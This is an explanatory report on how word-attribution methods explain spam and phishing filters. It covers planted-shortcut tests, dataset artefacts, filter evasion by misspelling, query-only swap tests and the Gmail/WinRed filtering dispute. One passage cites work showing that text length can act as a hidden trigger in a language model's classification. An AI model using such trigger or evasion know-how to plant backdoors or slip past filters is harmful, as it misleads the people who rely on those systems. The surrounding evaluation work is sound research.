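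The closest test is in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025). They trained GPT-2, an early generative model, to classify film reviews, and used actors' names as shortcuts. When shortcut names appeared in only 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, inserting the misleading name lowered accuracy from 84 to 54 per cent on positive reviews and from 70 to 33 per cent on negative ones. When only 80 per cent of the training reviews with a given name belonged to one class, the misleading name still lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

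Eshuijs and colleagues computed attributions for 1,000 positive reviews, once with the shortcut name and once with a random name, and measured how well the scores separated the two. LIME and a new method both separated them better than integrated gradients. The new method traces label information back to input tokens through the model's attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and needs one pass through the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. The study didn't test gradient norms, the best method for BERT, so we don't know whether they would also have done best here.

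In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested gradient norms on six language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt listed worked examples, nearly all of which fitted two different rules. One example showed which rule was right, and a good attribution method should have ranked it among the top two examples. The gradient norm tended to be the best gradient method, as with BERT, and integrated gradients was the worst. But gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, and three of the six tasks were hard for every method.

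Deleting one example at a time generally worked best, partly because the tasks were designed to be unsolvable without the deciding example. It could still fail when a model had a default rule. On one task, Gemma-2-2B answered 98 per cent of questions correctly without the deciding example when its default rule was right, and 0.5 per cent when it was wrong. Deletion ranked the deciding example in the top two only 58 per cent of the time on that task. Similarly, if a prompted spam filter calls unclear messages spam by default, deleting the suspicious words may not change its answer.

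Ye and colleagues ranked whole examples in a prompt, a different task from ranking the words of a message. Their results justify testing the gradient norm as a method for a language model, but not choosing it without a test.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The investigator in a planted-shortcut test knows what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help someone who doesn't. They experimented only on images (X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs), training models to associate one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as defective if adding the signal to images from other classes moved more than 85 per cent of them into the associated class, and as normal if every such signal moved fewer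 than 10 per cent.

They tested four gradient-based attribution methods by measuring how similar pairs of heat-maps looked, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. For the hospital tag, the results were:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Defective model on tagged images, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.47–0.88 |
| Defective model against normal model, both on images without the tag | 0.32–0.75 |
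| Normal model on tagged images, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.41–0.81 |

The first row shows that the methods could often confirm a visible shortcut when given images that contained it. They did much worse with the blurred background, even when the investigator knew about it.

The second row represents an engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the defect. For three of the methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which they class as weak, so the maps did differ. But a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and an engineer usually has no sound model for comparison.

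The third row shows false alarms. With plain gradients on dog photographs, the normal model's maps matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the defective model's (0.71), so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the model used it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who weren't warned about possible shortcuts gave a defective model a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions. Those who also saw heat-maps gave it a 3, which was still not a rejection. A warning didn't change the median rating with heat-maps. The only group that rejected the defective model had both a warning and explanations that scored named concepts instead of pixels.

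It is unclear how far these results apply to text. A suspicious phrase is easier to name than a blurred background, and software can count how often it gets a high attribution. For example, in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) computed BERT's gradient norms for many texts, kept the five highest-scoring tokens in each, and grouped texts with similar tokens and scores. In a test with a planted two-token rule, one of three groups contained all 227 planted examples and nothing else, although the grouping did not use any information about which tokens were planted.

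The method also worked on real film reviews. It sorted 2,500 reviews that BERT had judged negative into five groups, one of which had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2" as its top tokens. In this group, 98 per cent of reviews contained a numerical rating, and the group included half of the 245 reviews with ratings. Grouping texts by BERT's own summaries, without attributions, had worked perfectly on the planted examples but failed on the film reviews, where only 12 per cent of the best group contained ratings. Integrated gradients also did poorly.

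Ebert and colleagues therefore give a partial answer for text. Analysts can find a lexical shortcut they did not suspect if enough of the texts contain it, but someone still has to recognise that the pattern is a problem. A shortcut absent from the sample stays hidden, like the hospital tag.

### Cues that are not words

Word highlights can only divide credit among words, so they are a poor way to show a cue such as length. Suppose a filter adds 3 points to the spam score of any message longer than 100 words, and a message has 150 different words. The methods treat those 3 points as follows:

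| Method | Share for each word |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out with deletion | 0, because 149 words are still over the limit |
| Shapley values with deletion | 0.02, because all 150 words share the credit equally |
| Any method that masks words and keeps the length | 0, because the length never changes |

If the message had exactly 101 words, leave-one-out with deletion would instead give every word the full 3 points. None of these results would lead an analyst to suspect length. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) showed that text length can trigger a language model's classification, so the problem extends beyond invented rules.

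With the ordered-pair shortcut, a method with perfect precision highlights A and B in every message, whatever its class, so the highlights don't show that the order of the two tokens decides the class. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could work out even a simple positional rule from a dozen highlighted texts, which is one reason they limited their test to shortcuts based on particular tokens.

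Style is spread over many words and how they fit together. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite texts in formal or casual English, so that style correlated with the label during training. They reversed the correlation in a second test set. On a task with four emotions, BERT's macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives all classes equal weight, fell from 0.81 to 0.31, and that of Llama-3-8B, a much larger language model, fell from 0.74 to 0.42.

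Zhou and colleagues computed SHAP values only for shortcuts made of words, but these values show how a cue can become harder to see when it takes many forms. In one version of their restaurant reviews, the word "honestly" went with high ratings. In another, country names went with high ratings and city names with low ones. Reversing either cue lowered BERT's accuracy by about 27 percentage points, but the average SHAP value towards the top rating was 1.58 for "honestly" and only 0.19 for country names. Part of the gap may arise because the tokenizer splits some names into several tokens, which divides the attribution among them.

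An analyst can look for these cues more directly by adding neutral text to a message, moving a paragraph or rewriting a casual message formally, then checking whether the score changes.

### Running the test on a spam filter

A team that trains its own transformer filter can adapt the protocol. A linear filter doesn't need it, because its attributions can be read from the formula. For a training set of 10,000 messages, the steps would be:

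1. **Choose the cues.** Use one single-token cue and at least one two-token cue that resembles a suspected problem, such as a footer phrase that matters only next to a link. Single tokens alone make most methods look too good.
2. **Create the planted messages.** Copy 2,000 random training messages, insert the new tokens, and label half of the copies spam and half legitimate according to the rule, whatever the messages say. Add the copies to the training set. For a two-token cue, also put one of the tokens alone into some ordinary messages and keep their labels. Make another 500 planted messages from mail outside the training set for testing.
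3. **Train two filters.** Train one on the mixed data and a control on the original data, with the same model design, tokenizer and settings as the deployed filter.
4. **Check that the shortcut worked.** On the planted test messages, the first filter should get close to 100 per cent right and the control about 50. On ordinary mail, they should perform almost equally well. If the first filter gets only 80 per cent of the planted messages right, the planted tokens are not a reliable answer key.
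5. **Compute the attributions.** Use the exact settings planned for real investigations, including the baseline, the replacement for missing words and the number of copies. Explain the class that the filter chose, which means reversing the signs of spam attributions when it chose "legitimate".
6. **Look for false alarms.** Run the same methods on the control filter. If a method ranks the planted tokens highly there too, it may be reacting to unfamiliar tokens and not to the shortcut. This step goes beyond the original protocol and follows from the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found.
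7. **Score the methods.** Calculate precision and mean rank separately for short and long messages, and include a random ranking for comparison.
8. **Repeat the training.** With 500 test messages, a single-token precision of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.013, but this doesn't include differences between training runs. Two or three more runs would show whether the best method stays the same.

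A second round can use a more realistic cue, along the lines of Eshuijs and colleagues. The team could put an ordinary phrase into 0.3 to 1 per cent of the training messages and make 80 to 90 per cent of those messages spam. The filter will then use the phrase only some of the time, so the team has to measure its effect on each test message by swapping it for a neutral phrase of the same length and recording how much the score changes. Where the swap changes the score a lot, a good method should give the planted phrase clearly higher attributions than the neutral one.

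The test requires moderate compute for small models. All of the experiments by Bastings and colleagues, with two model types, three datasets and three shortcuts, took 35 hours on four-core accelerators. A customer of a commercial filter usually can't run the test, because it requires retraining the model. Testing a similar open model instead wouldn't settle which method to use on the filter, since the best method for one model may do badly on another.

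Even when the filter's owner runs the test, it evaluates methods on a retrained copy, not the deployed filter. The team should therefore choose the method that does best on the two-token cues, use the one that needs less computation if two do about equally well, and repeat the test whenever the filter's model design changes.

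## Listing the features that spam and phishing filters use

A filter's owner usually wants a single list of the features the filter relies on. The rule for combining explanations of individual messages into that list can change which features rank highest.

### From single messages to one list

The usual way to rank features is by mean absolute attribution, which averages the absolute value of a feature's attribution over all messages, counting zero where the feature is absent. This score equals the share of messages that contain the feature times its average absolute attribution in those messages, so a common word with a weak effect can rank above a rare word with a strong one.

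Suppose the owner explains the filter's decisions on 1,000 messages, half of them spam, by deleting words. The last column uses Zhang and colleagues' rule, which takes the square root of the share of messages.

| Word | Messages containing it | Attribution when present | Mean absolute score | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wallet | 10 spam | +4 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| your | 400 spam, 200 legitimate | +0.3 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
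| account | 100 spam, 100 legitimate | +1 in spam, −1 in legitimate mail | 0.20 | 0.45 |

"Wallet" can raise a message's spam probability from 12 to 88 per cent on its own, yet it has the lowest mean absolute score. "Your" rarely changes a decision, but it adds a little to the spam scores of 60 per cent of all messages. The mean absolute score is useful for learning how the filter treats typical mail. Ranking words by their strength when present is better for finding those that can get a message blocked, but each word should have to appear in a minimum number of messages, so that one seen twice can't top the list by chance.

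The row for "account" shows why each class needs its own list. In a transformer, the same word can count towards spam in one context and against it in another. "Account" averages +0.2 in spam and −0.2 in legitimate mail, so a single signed average across both classes is zero and the word drops off the list.

The baseline also affects the ranking. In a linear filter with Rousseeuw's average baseline, a word with weight w that occurs in a share q of messages scores w(1 − q) where it is present and −wq where it is absent. Its mean absolute score is 2|w|q(1 − q), compared with |w|q for deletion. A word with a weight of 0.5 that occurs in 95 per cent of messages therefore scores 0.475 by deletion but 0.0475 with the average baseline, because a word found in nearly every message does little to distinguish messages.

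The log-odds score is also the better choice here. Probabilities barely change in clear cases, so a list based on probability attributions would mostly describe borderline messages.

### What recent studies find

Much of the work on text messages uses the UCI SMS spam collection, which has 5,574 messages. In *Textual, Non-Textual, and Hybrid Feature Engineering for SMS Spam Classification*, Verma and Sadana (2025) trained naive Bayes and a support vector machine on word counts, on 22 hand-made features describing the message, and on both together. The support vector machine trained on both was the most accurate, at 98.3 per cent. They conclude that words carry most of the signal and that the other features add a small but measurable amount. Because this conclusion comes from comparing classifiers, it indicates which information is useful for the task, but a particular filter may use that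 information differently.

On the same collection, Uddin, Islam and colleagues (*ExplainableDetector*, 2025) reached 99.84 per cent with RoBERTa. They used LIME and Transformers Interpret, a tool based on integrated gradients, to explain its decisions on individual messages. According to the review *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), detectors for fraudulent text messages also use message length, counts of digits, special characters and misspelled words, and whether the message contains a link or a phone number. Designers include these features because they expect them to help, but the trained filter may not depend on them.

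Urgent language is a recurring feature in email filtering. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* examined 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o. Teesside University reports that XGBoost, a classifier made of decision trees, reached 96 per cent accuracy, and that urgency markers and sentence complexity were critical to this result. With so few emails, classifying two or three of them differently would change the accuracy by several percentage points.

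*Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) is a synthetic set of 77 legitimate and 69 phishing emails. Urgency is also more common in its phishing emails, as are external senders and requests for personal information. Links, attachments and generic greetings occur in both classes. But the creators used these cues when constructing the emails, so the counts partly reflect their idea of what phishing looks like.

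The words that stand out can be quite different on older data. Uddin and Sarker (2024), in *An Explainable Transformer-based Model for Phishing Email Detection*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on a public set of 11,322 safe and 7,328 phishing emails. In two phishing examples, LIME gave the highest scores to words that have little to do with stealing a password. These were "low", "price" and "software" in one email, and "megapixel", "get" and "free" in the other, which offered a free camera.

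Message length is harder to interpret. *EXPLICATE* (2025) used logistic regression on word features and hand-made phishing cues, with 193,002 emails from many sources. It reports that phishing emails were fairly consistent in length, while legitimate ones varied more and included some extremely long messages. That pattern could help a filter, but it could also come from the kinds of legitimate mail that were available.

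Urgency and words about accounts, identity or payment recur most clearly across the email studies. The evidence is thinner than you would expect from the number of studies, because the word scores often come from a few example messages instead of an average over a test set. "Your" also ranks very high in one study that is detailed enough to check across methods.

### One phishing email, three methods

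Sajad (2025), in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, trained two versions of DistilBERT on about 18,650 emails. The ordinary version was trained on clean text. For the noise-trained version, Sajad inserted, deleted or replaced about 10 per cent of the characters in 30 per cent of the training emails, and also trained the model to withstand small changes to its embeddings. Both versions classified about 98 per cent of clean test emails correctly. With 20 per cent of the characters corrupted, the noise-trained version classified 93.2 per cent correctly and the ordinary version 54.5 per cent, which is lower than the score from labelling every email legitimate.

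Sajad then explained both models' decisions on an email that reports unauthorised actions on the reader's account and demands confirmation of identity within 30 minutes. LIME used 1,000 altered copies, Partition SHAP 500 evaluations and integrated gradients 100 steps. The ordinary model gave the email a phishing probability of 0.99, with these attributions among each method's top ten:

| Word | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
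|---|---|---|---|
| your | +0.054 | +0.027 and +0.026 | +0.145 and +0.128 |
| identity | +0.035 | +0.010 | not in top ten |
| unauthorized | +0.028 | +0.021 | not in top ten |
| account | not in top ten | +0.022 | +0.080 |
| security | not in top ten | +0.015 | +0.120 |
| team | −0.016 | not in top ten | +0.115 |
| actions | −0.017 | not in top ten | +0.104 |
| to | −0.027 | not in top ten | +0.105 |

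LIME gives the two occurrences of "your" a single score. All three methods rank the word first, but their results for lower-ranked words differ even in sign. LIME counts "team", "actions" and "to" as evidence against phishing, while integrated gradients counts them as evidence for it. An analyst who used only one method would not see this. The scales also differ between methods, so only the signs and rankings are comparable.

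One response is to merge the methods, as Uddin, Mahiuddin and Sarker (2026) do with LIME and Transformers Interpret in *An explainable transformer-based model for phishing email detection*. They report that the combined explanation gives more consistent insights. For a word like "team", however, a combined score could be near zero, which would hide the methods' disagreement.

### The same email with misspellings

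Sajad edited the email by hand to imitate attempts to evade a filter. One variant drops "security" and contains "acc0unt" and "reslt". The other drops "unauthorized" and contains "acount", "conffirm" and "$ervice". The predictions held, but the rank of "your" did not always survive:

| Model and email | Phishing probability | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original | 0.99 | 1st | 1st | 1st |
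| Ordinary, "acc0unt" variant | 0.96 | 1st | 1st | 4th, negative |
| Ordinary, "acount" variant | 0.98 | 1st | 1st | not in top ten |
| Noise-trained, original | 0.99 | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Noise-trained, "acc0unt" variant | 0.98 | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Noise-trained, "acount" variant | 0.98 | 1st | 1st | 1st |

For the ordinary model, the integrated gradients score for "your" changed from +0.145 to −0.493 in the "acc0unt" variant, and the score for "failure" also changed sign. The words "to", "detected" and "and" scored highest. Sajad takes such shifts as a sign that the ordinary model depends on fragile surface patterns and that noise training makes explanations more stable.

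The LIME results support this less clearly. In the "acc0unt" variant, six of the ordinary model's original top ten words stayed in the top ten, compared with five for the noise-trained model. In the "acount" variant, six stayed for the ordinary model and seven for the noise-trained model. LIME and SHAP also ranked "your" first for the ordinary model throughout. The large swings may therefore come partly from integrated gradients itself, which can be unreliable on BERT-like models with a baseline of zeros.

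The models differed more clearly in how they treated the misspelled words. LIME gave "acc0unt" −0.133 in the ordinary model and −0.078 in the noise-trained one. The gap was wider for "acount" (−0.241 and −0.077). The correctly spelled "account" had scored +0.101 in the noise-trained model, so misspelling it turned evidence for phishing into weak evidence against it, even in the model trained to cope with misspellings. The emails still got caught because enough other words pointed to phishing.

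An attribution score can also change a lot when the prediction barely changes. LIME's score for "your" in the ordinary model rose from 0.054 to 0.411 while the phishing probability fell from 0.99 to 0.96. This is likely because the original email had more phishing cues, so the remaining ones kept the probability near 1 when LIME deleted "your". The higher score doesn't mean that the word became eight times as important to the filter.

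These results come from one email and two edited copies, without a formal measure of stability. Six more examples explained with LIME support the result for "your", which ranks first in all four emails that contain it. But one of those four is a genuine security alert, which the model wrongly flagged with a score of 0.59. "Your" may mostly indicate that a message is addressed to a customer, and both banks and fraudsters send such messages.

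### Evidence of fraud or of where the emails came from

Whether "your" belongs on the list depends on what the legitimate training emails looked like. Uddin and Sarker's dataset has the same size and class split as Sajad's, so the two are very probably the same. The safe emails in Uddin and Sarker's printed sample include gas-trading notes from 2000 and 2001, one of which begins with "enron". These notes come from the Enron corpus, the internal mail of an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The phishing examples include an advertisement for webcam dating and a weight-loss offer.

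A filter can do well on such data by separating one company's office mail from mass mailings. That would explain why "free" and "price" look like signs of phishing. It might also explain why "team", "meeting", "agenda" and "report" count towards legitimate mail in Sajad's examples. The strong weight of "your" towards phishing might have the same cause, since colleagues discussing gas deliveries have little reason to mention "your account". Nobody has tested this explanation for "your", but the false alarm on the security alert is consistent with it.

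The problem is common because researchers often take the two classes from different sources. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) took all 2,500 of its phishing emails from the Nazario collection, dated 2015 to 2024, and all 2,500 of its legitimate ones from Enron. Anything that reveals the source or the decade, such as a date, a product name or a formatting habit, also reveals the label. In *EXPLICATE*'s dataset, the Enron part contains no phishing and the Nigerian fraud part contains no legitimate mail.

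Adding sources helps only if each contains both classes. *PhishSigma++* (2026) has an evenly balanced set of 29,142 emails:

| Source | Legitimate | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Enron | 11,419 | 0 |
| SpamAssassin | 3,152 | 1,860 |
| Phishing Pot | 0 | 7,893 |
| Nazario | 0 | 4,818 |

A filter that used only the source of each email, and treated everything from Enron and SpamAssassin as legitimate, would classify 93.6 per cent of these emails correctly. The only malicious emails it would miss are the 1,860 spam messages from SpamAssassin, and *PhishSigma++* reports worse results on that subset than on the phishing-only ones. Ordinary spam may also be more varied than phishing, so the worse results don't prove that the paper's filter used the source.

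Labels and formatting add further artefacts. In *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) reviewed the datasets in common use and found that most contain English emails from before 2010, often with ordinary spam labelled as phishing. One of their examples is a message in SpamAssassin that promises a holiday package and a Pentium PC. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) describes encoding errors, malformed characters and leftover HTML in the older collections, some of which have also lost full web addresses and attachment names. If a strange character or an HTML fragment ranks high in a feature list, the reason may be how the data was prepared. Missing web addresses can also make links rank low.

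### What current phishing contains

Recent phishing emails offer a partial check on which listed features are real evidence. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. Invoices were the theme of 16.2 per cent and accounts of 12.9 per cent, so payment and account words do describe a good part of current phishing. But promotions were the largest theme, at 21.3 per cent, and romance accounted for 11.9 per cent. A filter that relies mainly on account warnings would have little evidence for flagging promotion or romance emails.

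Links are also a useful cue, since visiting one was the only requested action in 73 per cent of the emails. But 59 per cent of the invoice emails instead asked the reader to make contact by phone or a messaging service. Park and colleagues found that such requests rose from 6.7 per cent of invoice phishing in 2015 to 46.9 per cent in 2025. Phone numbers may therefore deserve more weight in invoice emails than a filter trained on old mail gives them.

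Scammers can change their wording while keeping the same trick. Account phishing, for example, has moved from words such as "mailbox" to "cloud", "files" and "storage". A filter with "mailbox" near the top of its list has learned a real sign of fraud that is now less useful, so it needs newer training data. An artefact such as "enron" calls for data from different sources instead. Text filters also miss cues in attachments. About 5 per cent of the emails carried a PDF, which often contained the story while the email itself was short.

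The collection contains no legitimate mail, so it can't show how well any of these features separates fraud from honest messages. Real companies also send invoices that mention payments and emails that contain links.

### Tests on other sources and later mail

A filter that has learned signs of fraud should also work on mail from other sources. Pajola and colleagues trained six types of classifier on each of eight datasets and tested them on all eight. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of phishing emails caught with the share of flagged emails that are phishing. A filter that flags every email can have a fairly high F1, so the third row below gives that filter's score for comparison, calculated from the share of phishing in each dataset.

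| Filter | CEAS | Enron | SpamAssassin | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression trained on CEAS | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| DistilBERT trained on CEAS | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Flagging every email | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT trained on Chataut | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Logistic regression was nearly perfect on CEAS but did worse than flagging everything on Enron and SpamAssassin. DistilBERT generalised better, but lost this advantage when trained on Chataut, a newer dataset in which 80 per cent of the emails are phishing. It scored 1.00 on Chataut, but its scores elsewhere match those of a filter that flags every message. Attributions for the Chataut-trained model on Chataut emails could be entirely faithful and still list features that are useless on other mail.

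Sajad also reports 99.4 per cent accuracy on clean CEAS emails as a cross-domain result. But Sajad trained new models on one part of CEAS and tested them on another, so the result doesn't show that the features learned from the first dataset carry over.

Tests on newer material show large drops as well. Verma and Sadana's best SMS filter fell from 98.3 to 74.38 per cent on a modern mixture of text messages, Telegram messages and emails. The channel changed as well as the period, so age alone may not explain the drop. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* cites losses of up to 40 percentage points when older types of classifier, trained on old collections, were tested on Pajola and colleagues' synthetic dataset. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the legitimate and the phishing emails in that set, so classifiers can't separate them by source, though the different prompts used for the two classes may have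 left traces that reveal the label.

These tests measure accuracy, so they can show that some features fail to carry over, but not which ones. To find those features, a filter's owner can compute a separate list for each source that contains both classes and look for features that are missing from some lists or change sign. The owner can also train a small linear classifier to distinguish one source's legitimate mail from another's, such as Enron's from SpamAssassin's. All of this mail is legitimate, so any word that is important to both this classifier and the phishing filter may indicate the source rather than phishing.

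## Explaining a deployed filter through queries alone

An outsider who wants to know why a commercial filter blocked a message can usually only send the filter more messages and record the outcomes. In a paired swap test, the outsider sends two messages that differ in one feature, such as a word or a link. If the outcomes differ reliably, that feature caused the difference. When a filter returns a score, the outsider can also compute word attributions with methods such as LIME and SHAP.

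### Designing a swap test

Many filters reveal only a verdict, which changes only if the swap moves the message across the threshold. Suppose an outsider tests the toy filter at a threshold of 50 per cent by replacing one word with a word that the filter ignores:

| Words in the message | Word replaced | Spam probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| free, prize | prize | 0.98 to 0.27 | changes to legitimate |
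| prize | prize | 0.27 to 0.12 | stays legitimate |
| free, prize, meeting | meeting | 0.88 to 0.98 | stays spam |

The second and third tests would suggest that "prize" and "meeting" don't matter, although both affect the score. It helps to try the same swap in several messages, including some that the filter only just flags or only just lets through.

Chance can also produce a difference. If a swap has no effect, a pair with different outcomes is equally likely to differ in either direction, so the probability that n such pairs all differ in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. This is 1 for a single pair, 0.06 for five pairs and 0.03 for six. An investigator therefore needs at least six pairs with different outcomes, all in the same direction, to meet the usual 5 per cent standard.

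Failed replications need to be repeated too. If a filter flags none of ten emails, it could still flag up to 26 per cent of such emails, at 95 per cent confidence. After only one unflagged email, that limit is 95 per cent.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Six copies sent to one account within a minute may not be, because the filter could react to the repetition. The investigator should spread the pairs over several accounts and days and alternate which version goes first. Sending a few pairs of identical messages will show how often the outcomes differ without any swap.

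### Filters that adapt to the account

Two people can get different results for the same email because some filters learn from what their users do. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, measured this during the 2020 US election. The four computer scientists at North Carolina State University created 34 new accounts on each of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for mail from 236 candidates. They left 22 accounts on each service untouched. In the others, they read all the mail, moved everything from the inbox to the spam folder, or moved everything from spam to the inbox. Gmail responded strongly to the moves:

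| Gmail accounts | Democratic emails in spam | Republican emails in spam |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| After five rounds of moving inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| After five rounds of moving spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

Reading the emails made almost no difference, and neither did the age, ethnicity or gender that the researchers assigned to the account holder. Moving mail out of the spam folder had little effect on Outlook's and Yahoo's filtering.

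Both messages in a pair therefore need to go to accounts with the same history. Results from new accounts may not hold for people who have sorted their mail for years. Gmail also put a larger share of campaign mail into spam in weeks when more of it arrived (the correlation was about 0.45 for each party), so a large batch of test emails might affect the results.

### The Gmail link dispute

In August 2025, the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory reported a swap test on Gmail. According to Townhall, the firm sent emails that were identical except for the donation link. Gmail put a warning on the version linking to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, and sent it to spam. The version linking to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent, went to the inbox.

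The number of emails the firm sent is unknown. Reason's *Donald Trump's Antitrust Enforcers Continue Their Harassment Campaign Against Google* (2025) reports that the New York Post, which broke the story, had a memo from the firm but did not answer a request for it. The firm's video shows only one pair of emails. Each email links to a different Google Doc, which contains the link to the fundraising platform, so the swap changed the document as well as the platform. Gmail marked the WinRed version with "This message seems dangerous", but both emails reached the inbox.

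Reason repeated the test, once with Google Docs and once with direct links, and Gmail flagged none of the emails. The Tennessean, a newspaper, got no warning either. But both may have tested after WinRed was removed from the blocklist that the warning depended on, which is run by SURBL, a Dutch company. *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire*, an emailexpert commentary sympathetic to SURBL, dates the removal to 20 August. Reason published its results on 5 September without saying when it ran the tests.

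On 28 August, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote to the head of Google's parent company. He cited reports that Gmail routinely blocked Republican messages but not similar Democratic ones, and warned that this might be an unfair or deceptive practice (FTC, 2025). He did not announce an investigation, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted. A Google spokesperson told Axios that Gmail used objective signals, such as how often people marked an email as spam, and applied them equally to all senders.

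Google soon told Ferguson that the warning had appeared after SURBL put the fundraising organisation on its abuse list, and that other signals had contributed, according to Le Mahieu's *Google Promises Change After 'Abuse List' Labeled GOP Emails 'Dangerous'*. Targeted Victory was therefore right that WinRed links could trigger a warning, though its public test was far too small to show this. Google also said it had stopped using SURBL's list.

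SURBL attributes the listing to how the emails were sent. It monitors spamtraps, addresses that were never signed up for any mail, so a sender who reaches many of them has probably bought or harvested addresses. SURBL's chief executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, told Krebs on Security (2025) that WinRed had consistently sent mail far more aggressively than ActBlue and that the political content was irrelevant. The Estonian company Koli-Lõks also found that WinRed's emails reached its traps far more often than ActBlue's, with a nearly fourfold increase in the last week of July 2025. Differences in total mail volume could explain part of the gap, but addresses that were never signed up shouldn't receive any mail.

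WinRed sees the blocklists as foreign interference in American elections. Its *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down* alleges that services such as SURBL and Spamhaus, another blocklist operator, had labelled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering", but gives no source for the quotation. If an operator did list senders for their politics, Gmail would have imported that bias along with the list. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* argues that even if the filtering is legitimate, a few companies hold unaccountable power over political communication, an objection the spamtrap data doesn't address.

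### Why the link carried weight

A link to WinRed tells a filter which party the platform serves, but it also points to a domain with a record of complaints and spamtrap hits. Swapping it for an ActBlue link changes both at once. Other swaps could have separated the two explanations while WinRed was on the list:

| Test email | If Gmail reacts to the party | If Gmail reacts to the domain's record |
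|---|---|---|
| Republican appeal with a WinRed link | warning | warning |
| The same appeal with a link to a domain without a record | warning | no warning |
| Shop advertisement with a link to a blocklisted shop | no warning | warning |

A swap test can show which feature changed the outcome, but not why the filter gives it weight. In this case the reason was in an outside database, so analyzing the email's wording would not have revealed it, and the same email could get a warning one week and none the next.

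The sender might not be responsible for the record. Google told The Tennessean that the blocklisting came after campaigns emailed WinRed links to people who hadn't opted in. WinRed says more than 7,000 campaigns use its platform. A campaign with a carefully kept mailing list could therefore get a warning because of mail that others sent.

Google's claim that it applies the same rules to every sender could also be true even if the results are unequal, and Ferguson complained mainly about the results. Suppose a filter counts spam reports the same way for every sender, but users report one party's mail more often because they dislike the party. The filter would then block more of that party's mail without any rule that mentions politics.

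### What the 2022 study measured

Both sides also cite Iqbal and colleagues' study, often inaccurately. Krebs on Security calls it a debunked study by political consultants, but political consultants did not write it. WinRed writes that Gmail marked 59% more Republican emails as spam. The researchers use similar wording, but Gmail marked 67.6 per cent of Republican emails as spam and 8.2 per cent of Democratic ones, a difference of about 59 percentage points. Republican emails were therefore about eight times as likely to be marked as spam.

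Unlike Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo marked Democratic emails as spam more often than Republican ones. Outlook's rates were 95.8 per cent for Democratic emails and 75.4 per cent for Republican ones, and Yahoo's differed by 14.2 percentage points. These results count against the view that Gmail simply recognised worse mail, because all three services were filtering mail from the same candidates. However, each service may have had different information about the senders.

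Iqbal and colleagues couldn't make candidates send identical emails, so they looked for pairs that were already similar. They matched emails on ten properties, such as the number of words, links and images, and separately on words that indicate the topic. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 percentage points in every comparison, so differences in the measured content explain only part of it.

The researchers didn't match the emails on any characteristics of the sender. They reasoned that large marketing companies had sent most of the mail and that a filter was very unlikely to penalise an email for coming from one of them. Four companies sent over 80 per cent of the Republican emails and four sent over 80 per cent of the Democratic ones, but only two companies were in both groups. In 2025, Axios quoted Google's spokesperson as saying that Gmail considers whether an ad agency sends a lot of mail that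 people often mark as spam. The study therefore shows a large difference in how Gmail treated the two parties' emails, but it can't separate the effect of party from that of the sender's reputation.

### Later developments

In January 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the Republican National Committee's lawsuit over earlier emails. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, reports that the grounds included that the committee was not a Gmail user and that the rules for carriers such as railways fit email poorly. The court did not decide how the filter worked.

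Dropping SURBL's list did not end the warnings. In March 2026, a Republican project called Inbox.GOP posted a Gmail warning that the destination of a link to a WinRed page "has hosted phishing sites before". Townhall reproduced the warning. If Google had stopped using SURBL, this warning must have had another basis. The project also claimed to have found a serious bias in more than 12,000 emails.

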